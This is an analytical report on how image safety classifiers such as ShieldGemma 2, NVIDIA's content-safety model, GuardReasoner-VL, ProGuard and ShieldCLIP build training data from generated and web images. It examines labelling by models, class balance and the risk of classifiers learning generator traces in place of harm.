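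Meta has moved its main effort to a new family of models called Muse. Hindustan Times' *Meta unveils Muse media generation models, and signals shift to proprietary AI* reported that Muse would eventually replace the openly available Llama models, of which Llama Guard is an offshoot. One Muse model, Muse Glimmer, is openly available and accepts images. NVIDIA (2026) advises anyone deploying it to add appropriate guardrails. NVIDIA's catalogue entry for the model lists the released files, which include compressed versions and an image encoder but no guard model.

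Meta still builds safety classifiers for its own use. Clubic's *Meta dévoile Muse & Wonder, ses premiers modèles d’IA « frontier »* reported in October that Meta had added classifiers around its most powerful model, Muse Wonder Full, after it could not rule out a high chemical and biological risk. Neither that article nor Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), mentions a public release of those classifiers. The announcement describes training the models themselves to protect private information and refuse harmful requests. Meta promised a fuller safety report, which may give more detail.

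Meta says Llama Guard 4 does not support generated images. This restriction has become a bigger problem now that Meta's own image generator, Muse Image, is available in the Meta AI app, in Instagram Stories in the United States and in WhatsApp in some countries. Any of its pictures could end up in a chatbot that uses Llama Guard 4.

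## How did Google produce the training images for ShieldGemma 2?

Google generated about 30,000 images to match its policies, took another 120,000 from the web, and then generated more based on an older text classifier's mistakes. Gemini 2 Flash, a large Google model that accepts images, assigned the training labels. *ShieldGemma 2* describes these steps in far more detail than Meta has published about its own images. Google hasn't disclosed how many images it based on the older classifier's mistakes, or how accurate the labels are.

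### From a policy to a picture

Google began by writing a definition of the problem for each policy, with the rule, its exceptions, the format of the inputs and outputs, and a few solved examples for a model to imitate. It hasn't published the exceptions, but *ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives some for Google's earlier text classifier. That classifier's violence policy allows exposed organs in a medical or scientific context, and its policy on sexual content allows anatomical terms in sex education. ShieldGemma 2's default policies contain no such exceptions. If Google used similar exceptions when it prepared the images, ShieldGemma 2 may accept a surgical photograph even though the operator's policy text has no medical exception.

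Google's software then built taxonomies, which are trees of categories that run from broad headings down to specific entries called leaves. Each tree covers one way images can differ, such as the topic, the demographic group shown, the context, the region or the artistic style. In the topic tree for dangerous content, for example, the broad heading "terrorism" contains the narrower entry "arms and ammunition".

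The software writes an image prompt by combining leaves from the different trees. In the paper's example, the topic is terrorism and ammunition, the context is social media, the region is Africa and the style is Pointillism. The resulting prompt describes a Pointillist painting of a man firing an AK-47 into a busy market in Marrakech while people flee.

The prompt has a particular city in place of "Africa" but leaves out "social media". The picture doesn't show social media, so if Google counted it towards its coverage of that topic, it would overstate the coverage.

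It is also debatable whether the painting breaks the policy on dangerous content, which prohibits images that facilitate or encourage real-world harm, because the painting could be terrorist propaganda or a protest against terrorism. It might fit the violence policy better, but the prompt doesn't mention blood or injuries. Google left that decision to a separate labelling step.

Google then used its image generator, Imagen, to produce around 10,000 images per policy in various shapes and resolutions. Google assessed the results and used them to adjust the model settings, refine the taxonomies and add more solved examples before generating again. For instance, if Google found that pixel art reduced a wound to a few red squares, it could use that style less often for gore. The paper doesn't give the number of rounds or the results of the assessments.

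### How quickly the combinations multiply

The number of possible combinations across the five trees is the product of their leaf counts. If every tree has the same number of leaves, 10,000 images cover the combinations as follows.

| Leaves per tree | Possible combinations | Average images per combination |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 243 | 41 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 3,200,000 | 0.003 |

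Google hasn't published the size of its trees. Even ten leaves per tree would leave at least 90% of the combinations without an image.

If the software picked leaves at random from trees with ten leaves each, each leaf would appear in about 1,000 images and each pair of leaves in about 100. Terrorism in Africa would appear about as often as terrorism in Europe, so the classifier would be unlikely to learn to treat the region as a sign of danger. Most combinations of all five leaves would be missing, but training probably doesn't require, for example, a Pointillist image of every type of attack in every region.

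This method only works if the software's pairings are balanced. If it mostly paired terrorism with Africa or the Middle East, the classifier would learn a stereotype from the generated images. Google doesn't say how often the software used each pairing.

For the earlier text classifier, Google used a language model to replace an identity term in a finished example, such as one nationality with another. The new example kept the old label after a human check. This is less direct with images, because the developer has to generate a new picture or edit the old one, and other details may change along with the person's identity.

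### The general method

*ShieldGemma 2* credits its pipeline to *Orchestrating Synthetic Data with Reasoning* (Davidson, Seguin and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper that introduced a framework called Simula. The same five researchers gave a fuller account in *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026). Davidson and Harkous (2026) call Simula a "key enabler" for ShieldGemma in a Google blog post, *Designing synthetic datasets for the real world*. Google released ShieldGemma 2 a year before the fuller account appeared, so it may not have used every step described there.

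Simula builds each tree one level at a time. A model proposes subcategories for each heading several times, which makes unusual ones more likely to appear. The model then reviews the proposals and adds, removes, merges or rewrites them. It can also write a plan for the next level so that all the branches are about equally detailed.

Before combining leaves, the model decides which trees go together and how much weight each combination gets. This prevents absurd requests, such as a horror novel for toddlers. Scenarios written one at a time tend to resemble each other, so the model writes several different ones from the chosen leaves and uses only some of them. It can also make a chosen share of the scenarios more complex.

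Finally, the critic compares each finished item with its requirements, and the system rejects or repairs items that fail. For the market scene, the critic could check whether the painting is Pointillist and whether the man is firing a gun. This would catch many softened images. However, Google mentions similar checks only for ShieldGemma 2's test set, so it may not have applied them to the training images.

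Davidson and colleagues tested how complete the trees were by comparing them with taxonomies written by experts. For harmful online content, Simula's tree contained 75% of the experts' concepts, while a tree the model wrote without the critic and repeated proposals contained 59%. Simula also added relevant concepts that the experts didn't have, about 86% as many as were on the experts' list. The judge was a model from the same family as the one that built the trees, which may have inflated the results.

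If ShieldGemma 2's trees had similar gaps, its generated training images could be missing whole kinds of harm. Google also used its internal image pipeline for the test set, so the test could have the same gaps, and a high score wouldn't rule them out.

The 2026 experiments used only text, so they provide little evidence of how well an image generator follows such detailed prompts. Davidson and colleagues expect Simula to work for other kinds of data but leave testing this to future work, even though Google had already used the method to produce ShieldGemma 2's training images.

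### Natural images chosen by their captions

The 120,000 natural images came from WebLI, a Google dataset of around 10 billion web images with captions. Google took a large random sample and ran a text safety classifier on the captions. It kept images whose captions had more than a 0.1 probability of violating at least one policy category, according to the classifier, then drew the final 120,000 at random from these. WebLI dates from 2022, before image generators became widespread, so it probably contains few generated images.

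If the probabilities were accurate, a caption just above the 0.1 threshold would be harmful only about one time in ten. The filter would therefore have kept many harmless images on related subjects, such as a chef's knife or a poster for a crime drama, and these make useful safe examples.

A caption filter misses images whose captions don't mention the harm. A photograph of a severe injury might be captioned "Saturday night" or have only a file name, and a news photograph of a fatal crash might be captioned "the scene on the motorway". The filter may also miss harm described in slang or in languages that the text classifier handles poorly. Google limited its work on ShieldGemma 2 to English, but people also caption harmful images in other languages.

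ShieldGemma 2 is not given the caption, so training on a photograph of an injury with an explicit caption can still help it recognise the same injury in a photograph without one. The missing images matter mainly if they look different from the ones Google kept. They may well look different, because news agencies and stock-photo sites write detailed captions, while people often post blurry phone pictures with no description. A classifier trained mostly on professional pictures could do worse on phone pictures.

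The filter can also make the opposite mistake and keep a picture of shoes captioned "killer heels". This does little harm if the label is correct, because the picture becomes an easy safe example.

The final random draw didn't balance the three policies. If 80% of the captions that passed the filter were about sex, Google would have drawn about 96,000 images with sexual captions and only 24,000 for the other two policies combined. The generated images would partly correct this imbalance, since there were around 10,000 for each policy. Google doesn't report how the natural images were divided among the policies.

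### How much of the training set was generated?

Excluding the images based on the older classifier's mistakes, the training set had about 150,000 images, of which 30,000 (20%) were generated. If Google added another 10,000 generated images, the share would rise to 25%, and if it added 30,000, to 33%.

Generated images made up 20% of the training images but may have made up a larger share of the harmful examples. In Google's generated test set, an average of 46% of the images violated the policy. At that rate, 13,800 of the 30,000 generated training images would be harmful. If 10% of the 120,000 natural images were also harmful, they would add 12,000, and more than half of the harmful examples would be generated. Google doesn't report either rate for the training set, so this calculation only shows that a larger share is possible.

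The number of images also differs from the number of training examples. Google trained the classifier for 4,000 steps with 64 examples per step, or 256,000 examples including repeats. If Google paired each of the 150,000 images with one policy, training used each image 1.7 times on average. If Google paired every image with all three policies, there were 450,000 possible examples, and training ended before using them all.

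### Borderline images from disagreements about text

To bring the small classifier closer to Gemini's judgement on difficult cases, Google generated image prompts on which ShieldGemma 1, its earlier text classifier, disagreed with a much larger judge based on Gemini. ShieldGemma 1 had wrongly flagged some of these prompts and missed others that were harmful. Google then made images from the prompts and added them to the training set as borderline examples.

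Checking prompts takes much less computation than checking finished pictures. If the two models disagree on 5% of prompts, a developer has to check 20,000 prompts to find 1,000 disagreements, but only has to generate images for those 1,000. Finding as many disagreements among finished pictures, at the same rate, would mean generating all 20,000.

A prompt that is hard to judge as text doesn't always produce an image that is hard to judge. ShieldGemma 1 may miss a prompt that uses unfamiliar sexual slang, but the resulting picture may be plainly pornographic, and any image classifier could recognise it. Conversely, the prompt "a child with a toy gun" is easy to judge as text, but the toy in the picture may look exactly like a real weapon. A search for disagreements about text would probably miss this prompt, even though the image would be a useful borderline example.

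In other cases, both the text and the image are hard to classify. A text classifier might misclassify a prompt for an actor covered in stage blood, and an image classifier might misclassify the picture for the same reason. So the method probably finds some useful images along with many easy ones. Google could have found difficult images more directly by running an early version of ShieldGemma 2 on generated pictures and keeping those it labeled differently from Gemini.

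ShieldGemma 1 was also an odd choice for judging violence. Google trained it on six kinds of harm but generated data for only four, and violence wasn't one of the four. Only 70 examples in its test data were labelled as violent, and Google didn't report its performance on them. Some of its disagreements with Gemini about violence may therefore have come from too little training rather than from difficult prompts.

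Keeping the prompts on which the two models disagree also concentrates Gemini's mistakes. Suppose that, of 1,000 prompts, ShieldGemma 1 is wrong about 100 and Gemini is wrong about 30, and that their errors are independent. Both will be wrong about three prompts, so they will disagree on 124, of which ShieldGemma 1 is wrong about 97 and Gemini about 27. Gemini is wrong about only 3% of all prompts but 22% of the ones Google would keep. These errors may not carry over to the final labels if Gemini 2 Flash judged the finished images, but the images may well be difficult for it too.

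Davidson and colleagues' text experiments show why this could matter. They trained Gemma 3 4B, the model that Google turned into ShieldGemma 2, on material written by a larger Gemini model. On school mathematics, where the larger model answered 88% of questions correctly, complex examples raised accuracy by 10% more than simple ones. On law exams, where it answered only 57% correctly, more data helped only when the examples were simple. Complex examples may therefore help little if the model that labels them is often wrong.

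### What the borderline images changed

Google used its generated test set to compare ShieldGemma 2 with a version trained without the borderline images. The table gives the F1 scores and approximate error counts. The counts are calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming exactly 500 test images per policy.

| Policy | F1 with borderline images | F1 without them | False alarms, with / without | Missed images, with / without |
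|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.6 | 88.6 | 25 / 29 | 20 / 17 |
| Dangerous content | 93.7 | 91.3 | 14 / 27 | 27 / 30 |
| Violence | 85.0 | 82.3 | 35 / 45 | 15 / 17 |

The paper's text reports a 2.6% drop for dangerous content, which matches the relative change between the scores in its table. The absolute difference is 2.4 points.

The borderline images nearly halved the false alarms for dangerous content. An operator would notice that improvement, but it amounts to about 13 images, and the difference for violence is about 10. Google reports no repeated training runs or confidence intervals, so some of the improvement could be due to chance. For sexual content, false alarms fell slightly but missed images rose by a similar amount, so the two versions may just have used slightly different thresholds.

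The comparison also doesn't prove that the images helped because they were borderline. The version trained without them had fewer images overall and fewer generated ones. Since the test images were also generated, any extra generated images might have improved the scores. To separate these effects, Google could have replaced the borderline images with the same number of ordinary generated ones.

Google didn't test the effect of the main set of 30,000 generated images either. That would have required training another version on the natural images alone, or with more natural images in place of the generated ones. ShieldGemma 2 performed well against other classifiers on Google's tests, but it also had a different base model and different labels, and was trained on Google's own policies, so we can't tell from its scores how much the generated images contributed.

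### Labels from Gemini

Gemini 2 Flash labelled the training data using detailed policies and a few solved examples. Google had it break each decision into smaller questions, following a technique called Tree-of-Thoughts. For a picture of a car crash, the questions might be whether anyone is injured, how much blood is visible, and whether the image emphasizes the injury to shock viewers. Each answer determines the next question, until the model reaches a label.

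This let Google label far more data than it had for its text classifier, ShieldGemma 1. For that model, Google started with about 134,000 examples and used an algorithm to select 15,000 of the most informative and varied ones. Three people then rated each example, and the majority decided the label. Having three people rate the 150,000 images for ShieldGemma 2 would have required 450,000 judgements, many of them about disturbing pictures.

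An automatic labeller also makes policies easier to change. If Google decided to permit nudity in classical paintings, it could edit the instructions and have Gemini relabel the images. With human raters, it would have to retrain them and pay them to label the images again.

The drawback is that Gemini's mistakes can be consistent. If it labels every historical sword as dangerous, it may mislabel thousands of museum photographs. Three human labellers can also share a prejudice, but a majority vote removes many of their individual mistakes. Google had people check some labels for its evaluations, but it doesn't report how often Gemini's training labels agreed with human judgement. It also left Gemini 2 Flash out of the published comparison of classifiers. Readers therefore can't tell how reliable Gemini's labels were or how much of its ability the smaller model learned.

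Google trained ShieldGemma 2 to answer only "Yes" or "No" for a random half of the training data and to add a short explanation for the other half. A separate language model wrote these explanations by simplifying Gemini's longer reasoning. An explanation can show the classifier that, for example, an image is unsafe because of the open wound rather than the hospital bed. In normal use, the operator asks only for "Yes" or "No", so training on explanations doesn't slow the classifier down. Google doesn't report whether the explanations improved accuracy.

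### Turning "Yes" and "No" into a score

To turn the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" into a score, Google uses the same formula as for ShieldGemma 1:

score = (exp(LL(Yes) / T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes) / T) + exp(LL(No) / T) + 2α)

LL is the log likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability, and exp reverses the logarithm. T and α are settings that Google chooses.

If T is 1 and α is 0, the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". For example, if the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, with the remaining 0.2 spread over other words, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. An operator would flag this image with a threshold of 0.7 but not with a threshold of 0.8.

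Raising T makes the scores less extreme. With T at 2, the formula uses the square roots of the probabilities, and the score in the example falls to about 0.63. If α is 0, T doesn't change the order in which the classifier ranks images, so the operator can get the same decisions by adjusting the threshold instead.

The other setting, α, pulls the score towards 0.5, especially when the model gives little probability to either answer. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.02 and "No" has 0.001, the model has given most of the probability to other words. With α at 0, the score would still be about 0.95. With α at 0.1, it would be 0.12 / 0.221, or about 0.54.

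*ShieldGemma* used an α of 0 and a T of 1 for its published results, but *ShieldGemma 2* doesn't give the values it used. For its tests, Google chose the threshold that worked best. Using the model's plain "Yes" or "No" instead lowered F1 by only 0.8%, so operators who don't tune a threshold lose little on images like Google's. They may lose more on their own images, where harmful pictures could be much rarer.

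### No successor so far

Kurniawan, Zeng and Mullins (2025) announced ShieldGemma 2 in March 2025 in *Safer and Multimodal*. They hoped to offer smaller sizes, cover more kinds of harm and align the model with a taxonomy from MLCommons "in the near future". Google doesn't appear to have released such a version by early October 2026, and Google DeepMind's product page, *ShieldGemma 2*, lists only the original text models and ShieldGemma 2.

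Google announced a medical model built on Gemma 4 in *Introducing MedGemma 2*, while ShieldGemma 2 still uses Gemma 3. Google has also continued its internal work on safety classifiers. Davidson and Harkous describe Simula as the main source of synthetic data for the classifiers that protect Gemini on phones and on Google's servers.

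## Which other guard models use generated images, and which avoid them?

NVIDIA mostly avoids generated images. Three guards from research groups, GuardReasoner-VL, ProGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni, use some because their training data includes older datasets that contain them. A fourth, LlavaGuard, was trained on natural images. ShieldCLIP relies most on generated images, which make up all of its harmful images, but it is not itself a guard model.

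### NVIDIA's case for photographs

Singh and colleagues report that 99% of the images in NVIDIA's human-annotated training data are real photographs or text on a plain background. They present this as a remedy for what they say is a heavy reliance on generated images in two older datasets, VLGuard and MM-SafetyBench. They object to blurriness, low resolution and a lack of "the cultural texture of production content", meaning the pictures people send to a working product.

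The complaint about quality is probably weaker now, because developers can generate much sharper pictures than they could when MM-SafetyBench (2023) and VLGuard (2024) came out. The cultural complaint is harder to answer, because a generator asked for a family dinner will tend to draw the kind most common in its training data. The developer has to ask for variety explicitly, as Google did by including regions in its image prompts.

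The description of VLGuard may also be too broad. *GuardReasoner-VL* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) took two collections of hateful memes from VLGuard's processed data. People usually make memes by adding text to existing pictures, so at least some of VLGuard's images are probably not generated.

NVIDIA used these two datasets as its public tests of multimodal safety. If Singh and colleagues describe them correctly, NVIDIA trained its classifier on photographs and tested it largely on generated images. NVIDIA reports no version trained on generated images, so its results don't show that photographs made the classifier better. A fair comparison would replace some of the photographs with generated pictures of the same scenes, keep the prompts and labels, and test both versions on pictures from real users.

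### What the 99% covers

The figure combines photographs with text on a plain background, and Singh and colleagues don't report the share of each. If 30% of the images were plain text, only 69% would be photographs. Pictures of text can teach a classifier to read harmful writing, but not to recognise a weapon or a wound.

The 99% figure also applies only to the human-annotated examples, which are the largest part of the released dataset. Singh and colleagues list the other parts in roughly descending order of size: text-only conversations in 12 languages; harmless documents, charts and diagrams; examples of rules that an operator might set, such as limiting a chatbot to healthcare questions; and the output of NVIDIA's synthetic data pipeline. The figure doesn't cover any images in the synthetic data.

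NVIDIA says only that it trained the newer version on fewer than a million images. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety Model* reports about 86,000 training samples for the previous version, released in March 2026. Each sample had at most one image and some had none, so that version was trained on fewer than 86,000 images. The newer version added pictures from Wikimedia, whose sites host openly licensed material, so its total may be higher.

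Translation increased the number of examples without adding images. NVIDIA's annotators wrote prompts in English, and the company used Google Translate for the other languages. If every English example appeared in all 12 languages, 5,000 photographs would produce 60,000 examples. A Thai prompt would then have the same photograph, perhaps of an American street, as the English original. The dataset could therefore cover many languages and still lack the cultural variety that Singh and colleagues found missing from generated images.

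### The cost of finding a matching photograph

In one set-up, NVIDIA's annotators started with machine-written captions and searched archives for matching pictures, which an image generator could have produced instead. Because of the search, they completed 25–30% fewer examples in the same time than when they started from real images.

When the search failed, an annotator could skip the example or choose a different picture that still suited the prompt. Singh and colleagues report that annotators often had to use a different picture. This keeps the prompt but biases the dataset towards what the archives contain. The captions without a match probably described unusual scenes, for which a generator would have been most useful. NVIDIA could have generated pictures for these captions alone and used photographs for the rest, but Singh and colleagues don't report trying this.

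Starting from images introduced a different bias, because annotators discarded any picture that didn't suggest a meaningful safety-related prompt. The remaining pictures had an obvious link to a harm. In NVIDIA's third set-up, annotators supplied both the image and the prompt. NVIDIA used this set-up for categories where it had no ready-made prompts and captions, or only poor ones.

NVIDIA also told annotators to ignore very graphic images, marking each one as unusable and ticking a box to give the reason. This limited their exposure but probably left the human-annotated data with few pictures of extreme violence. The classifier would then have to judge the worst images from what it learned on milder ones.

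### What NVIDIA generated instead

NVIDIA produced its synthetic refusals and jailbreaks with an eight-stage pipeline that runs from collecting seed material to labelling the results. The pipeline also produced examples of harmful responses to harmless requests, which annotators rarely came across. For example, a user might send a photograph of a classmate and ask for a birthday caption, and the assistant might write an insult about the classmate's weight. Without such examples, the classifier could learn that a response is unsafe only when the request is unsafe, and it would miss the insult.

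Most assistants refuse or respond safely, so NVIDIA trained a small internal model to write unsafe responses for its images. It also collected responses from the general models Qwen, Gemma and Mixtral. Meta instead used jailbreaks to get unsafe responses from its Llama models.

Language models labeled some of the pipeline's output. One of these judges was Gemma 3 27B, which had also written responses for the human-annotated examples. If NVIDIA also used it to write responses in the pipeline, it may have judged some of its own work, and a model may miss the same problems when judging a response that it missed when writing it.

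### Guards that inherited generated images

Research groups rarely have annotators like NVIDIA's or image generators like Google's, so they usually combine public datasets. GuardReasoner-VL, developed at two universities in Singapore, takes its images-only data from UnsafeBench and four other collections, including the memes from VLGuard. UnsafeBench contains both natural and generated images, as *ShieldCLIP* notes in its survey of earlier datasets. GuardReasoner-VL was therefore trained on some generated images, even though its developers made none.

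Other guards later reused the images. *ProGuard* took natural and generated images from GuardReasoner-VL's collection and from T2ISafety, a benchmark for the safety of image generators. *GuardReasoner-Omni*, which shares several researchers with GuardReasoner-VL, used UnsafeBench directly.

| | GuardReasoner-VL | ProGuard | GuardReasoner-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 123,000 | 87,024 | 181,000 |
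| Types of input | Text, images, and text with images | Text, images, and text with images | The same, plus video and audio |
| Main sources of images | UnsafeBench, memes, SPA-VL and others | GuardReasoner-VL's collection, T2ISafety, LlavaGuard, BeaverTails-V and others | UnsafeBench, VLGuard, LlavaGuard, SPA-VL, VLSBench |
| Origin of safe and unsafe labels | Source datasets | Source datasets | Source datasets |
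| What models added | Reasoning from GPT-4o | Risk categories from a vote of three models | Reasoning, mostly from Qwen models |

*LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024), which judges images against a policy that the operator can change, supplied images to two of these guards. Human experts annotated its training images, each of which has a safety rating, a category and a rationale. *ProGuard* describes the images it took from LlavaGuard as real. Although LlavaGuard was trained on natural images, Helff and colleagues used it to moderate the output of image generators as well as to screen large datasets.

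Reusing datasets in this way saves effort, but it makes the guards less independent than they appear. If UnsafeBench lacks a certain kind of harm or contains mislabeled images, the training data for all three guards in the table may have the same gaps and errors. Agreement between these guards on a picture is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between guards with separate training data.

### Balancing images, text and labels

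ProGuard argues that earlier guards judge text better than images because their training data contained too much text. Llama Guard 4, for example, was trained on roughly three parts text to one part multimodal data. ProGuard uses nearly equal amounts of each type, with 29,070 text examples, 30,000 text-and-image examples, and 27,954 image-only examples. This should keep text from dominating training, but it doesn't guarantee that the images are as varied as the text.

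The developers also balanced safe and unsafe examples. All the requests in BeaverTails-V, their source of harmful text-image pairs, were unsafe, so they added harmless pairs from a dataset for training general vision-language models. The two sources may also differ in ways unrelated to safety. If the harmless pairs mostly ask for a simple description and the harmful ones ask for advice, the guard could separate them by the style of the question, and might then flag a harmless request for advice about a photograph.

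GuardReasoner-VL's initial training may have included no harmless requests about images. Liu and colleagues list only SPA-VL as a source of text-image pairs, and Wang and colleagues classify SPA-VL as containing only unsafe requests. If that classification is correct, the guard would have had to learn from text-only and image-only examples that a request about an image can be acceptable.

Combining datasets also combines their policies. One dataset might label every photograph of a rifle unsafe, while another labels photographs of rifles at a shooting range safe. A guard trained on both would receive contradictory labels for similar pictures. ProGuard's developers replaced the sources' risk categories with their own but kept the sources' safe or unsafe labels, so the new categories would not resolve such disagreements.

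Three vision-language models assigned a category to each unsafe image, and the team kept the category if at least two models agreed. They discarded about 7% of the images because no two models agreed. Overall, the three models agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.683, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

People then checked 300 examples across text, images and combinations of the two, and agreed with the vote more than 90% of the time. If the sample was split evenly among the three types, it included about 100 images, an average of fewer than four for each of ProGuard's 28 subcategories. The check could catch a general failure but easily miss a single category that the models consistently get wrong.

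### Explanations written to fit the label

GuardReasoner-VL and GuardReasoner-Omni write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, so every training example needed an explanation. GPT-4o wrote about 631,000 reasoning steps for GuardReasoner-VL, roughly five per example.

For GuardReasoner-Omni, a large Qwen model received each example from the text, image and video data with its correct label and wrote the explanation. If it refused because the content was too harmful, the developers passed the example to another Qwen model, so refusals did not remove the worst content from the training set.

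Giving the model the label keeps the explanation consistent with it, but the model may then produce an argument for a wrong label. If the source dataset labels a museum photograph of a sword as dangerous, the model can justify the label with a plausible argument about weapons, and the guard then learns both the wrong label and the bad reasoning. GuardReasoner-Omni's developers used a language model to review and correct the explanations over three rounds. This may improve the reasoning, but it is less likely to fix the label, which the developers treated as correct.

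### Making harder examples without new pictures

Liu and colleagues also made new examples by combining the text of two existing ones, merging their images into one picture, and labelling the result harmful if either original was harmful. A merged picture might place a holiday photograph beside a photograph of a stabbing, so the guard has to find the harmful half and can't rely on the overall impression. The merged pictures aren't generated images, because software only combines existing pictures.

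The labelling rule assumes that two harmless examples remain harmless when joined. This is usually true of unrelated examples, but a photograph of someone's front door and a question about picking locks could each be harmless alone and suspicious together. The rule would label this combination safe.

The team chose examples for merging by running a partly trained guard four times on the whole dataset and selecting those it got wrong every time. This method selects difficult examples, but also mislabelled ones that the guard answers correctly. Suppose 300 of 10,000 examples are mislabelled and the guard answers 270 of them correctly in all four runs. The team would count all 270 as failures. If the guard also fails every time on 400 correctly labelled examples, 270 of the 670 selected examples, or about 40%, are mislabelled.

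GuardReasoner-Omni changed this step to keep only examples on which the guard was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, removing those that were too easy or impossible. This probably also removes many wrong labels, along with some difficult examples that the guard never gets right. The change seems worthwhile for a guard built on inherited labels.

ProGuard's developers made its training harder by changing the policy. Like Meta, they shuffled and removed categories, but they sometimes removed the one the example violated. The correct answer was still "unsafe", and the guard had to name the missing risk itself. For example, if the list no longer included weapons, the guard had to flag an image of a bomb and suggest a suitable category.

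This prepares the guard for harms that the policy's writers didn't foresee, but it could cause problems for an operator who removes a category on purpose. A hunting shop that deletes the weapons category wants the guard to accept pictures of rifles, but ProGuard's training encourages it to treat the deletion as an oversight and flag the pictures anyway.

### When every harmful image is generated

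ShieldCLIP modifies CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text as lists of numbers and gives a picture and its caption similar lists. Image generators and chatbots use models like CLIP to interpret their inputs. ShieldCLIP's training moves the representation of harmful content towards that of a similar harmless scene, so it changes the output of the generator or chatbot that uses it rather than classifying content as harmful or safe. Its training data is still useful for comparison because a developer could train a guard on the same images.

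The team started with 195,000 natural images and their captions from two public collections, 165,000 from COCO and 30,000 from Flickr30k. A language model rewrote each caption to include a harmful concept, and an image generator made a picture from the new caption. To keep the new scene close to the original, the team chose each concept at random from the 50, out of 578, that best matched the caption. A harmful picture could therefore have a harmless counterpart with a similar setting, which helps training focus on what changed.

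The generated images were labelled by two older classifiers, NudeNet (2019), which detects nudity, and Q16 (2022), which detects violence and other disturbing content. An image counted as unsafe if either classifier flagged it. This catches more harmful images than either classifier alone, but it also produces more false alarms. If each wrongly flagged 5% of harmless images, and their mistakes were independent, together they would wrongly flag nearly 10%.

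In a check of 1,000 generated pairs, people agreed with 81% of the image labels and 86% of the text labels. If the image rate holds for the whole dataset, people would dispute the labels of about 37,000 of the 195,000 generated images.

The dataset also has a weakness that better labels wouldn't fix. The team treated all 195,000 natural images as safe, so all of the roughly 118,000 unsafe images are generated. These make up about 60% of the generated images. A guard trained on this data could learn to rely on signs of generation, such as unusually smooth skin, and classify real photographs of violence as safe.

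The safe generated images make this shortcut less reliable, since a guard that flagged every generated picture would be wrong about 40% of the time. A developer would also need harmful natural images to remove the shortcut. Google's training set for ShieldGemma 2 probably contained some, because Google chose web images whose captions might describe harm.

The ShieldCLIP team tested the new encoder in an older image generator, using a public set of prompts that tend to produce harmful pictures. The share of harmful pictures fell from 38.1% to 3.5%. It was 21.8% with the team's earlier encoder, which was trained on data that treated every generated pair as unsafe. NudeNet and Q16 labelled the training images and also counted the harmful pictures, so any harm that both classifiers miss would be absent from the training labels and these results. The team also checked its findings with other classifiers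 and human judges.

This test measures how the encoder handles written prompts, because the image generator uses only the text half of CLIP. It therefore provides no evidence that training on generated images teaches a model to recognise harm in a photograph.

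## Does training on generated images work for real photographs?

Training on generated images works to some extent for real photographs, but nobody seems to have measured how well for harmful images. A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that varied the share of generated images in a harmful-image classifier's training set and tested each version on photographs. The closest evidence comes from a 2024 benchmark that scored classifiers on natural and generated images separately, an October 2026 comparison of moderation tools with human judgements, and experiments on harmless subjects such as birds and faces.

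A classifier trained on generated images may not work as well on real photographs, for three reasons. The classifier may learn visual traces left by the generator, the images may not match their prompts, or the generator may repeatedly produce the same few kinds of scene.

### Recognising the generator instead of the harm

Image generators leave traces in their pictures, such as faint regular patterns in the pixels. A beach scene and a stabbing from the same generator can share these traces. If the generated images in a training set are harmful more often than the photographs, the classifier can reduce its training errors by using the traces to predict harm.

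In this example, half of the generated images are harmful, compared with 5% of the web images. These shares are invented, but the totals match Google's two main sets of images for ShieldGemma 2.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 15,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Web images | 6,000 | 114,000 | 120,000 |
| Total | 21,000 | 129,000 | 150,000 |

Suppose a classifier flags every generated image and nothing else. It catches 15,000 of the 21,000 harmful images, so its recall is 71%. Half of the images it flags are harmful, so its precision is 50%. It wrongly flags 15,000 of the 129,000 harmless images, a false positive rate of about 12%. It gets these results without using the content of the images, and its recall on the web images is zero.

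The classifier would normally learn from the content too, but it could still use the source as a clue. In this example, the odds that an image is harmful are 1 to 1 if it is generated and 1 to 19 if it comes from the web. If the classifier couldn't distinguish blood from paint in a red stain, it would therefore lean towards "unsafe" for a generated image and "safe" for a photograph. It would miss some real injuries, and a test set with the same mix of sources would partly hide the problem.

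*Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) describes this kind of mistake on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. The model learned the classes in stages, training at each stage on real pictures of the newest classes and generated pictures of the earlier ones. It then tended to assign real pictures from earlier classes to the newest classes, because only those had real pictures in its latest training. The same could happen to a guard trained on the *ShieldCLIP* data, in which every harmful image is generated.

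The developer can fix this by making the share of harmful examples the same in each source, so that the source no longer predicts the label. In the invented dataset, adding 270,000 harmless generated images would lower the harmful share of the generated images to 5%, matching the web images. Removing 108,000 harmless web images would instead raise the harmful share of the web images to 50%, but the classifier would lose many examples of ordinary pictures that it shouldn't flag. The developer could also keep every image and show each harmful web image 19 times as often as each harmless one, but the classifier might then memorise those 6,000 harmful images. Adding more harmful photographs would be better than any of these, but developers often use a generator because they don't have enough of them.

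### Balancing each subject as well as each source

Even if the totals are balanced, the source can still predict the label for a particular subject. *From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) gives an example with birds. In a set of photographs, most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. A developer adds generated pictures of landbirds on water and waterbirds on land until each type of bird appears equally often on each background. However, most generated pictures with water show landbirds, while most photographs with water show waterbirds. A model that can recognise generated pictures can therefore still guess the bird from the background.

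The same could happen with knives. If most photographs of knives show kitchens and the developer adds generated stabbings, the classifier could learn to treat knives as dangerous only in generated pictures, and so miss a photograph of a stabbing.

Qraitem and colleagues prove that adding generated images to photographs with this kind of imbalance always leaves some link between the label and the combination of subject and source. The added images don't change the proportions among the photographs, so the original imbalance remains. The proof doesn't cover removing photographs or changing how often training uses them.

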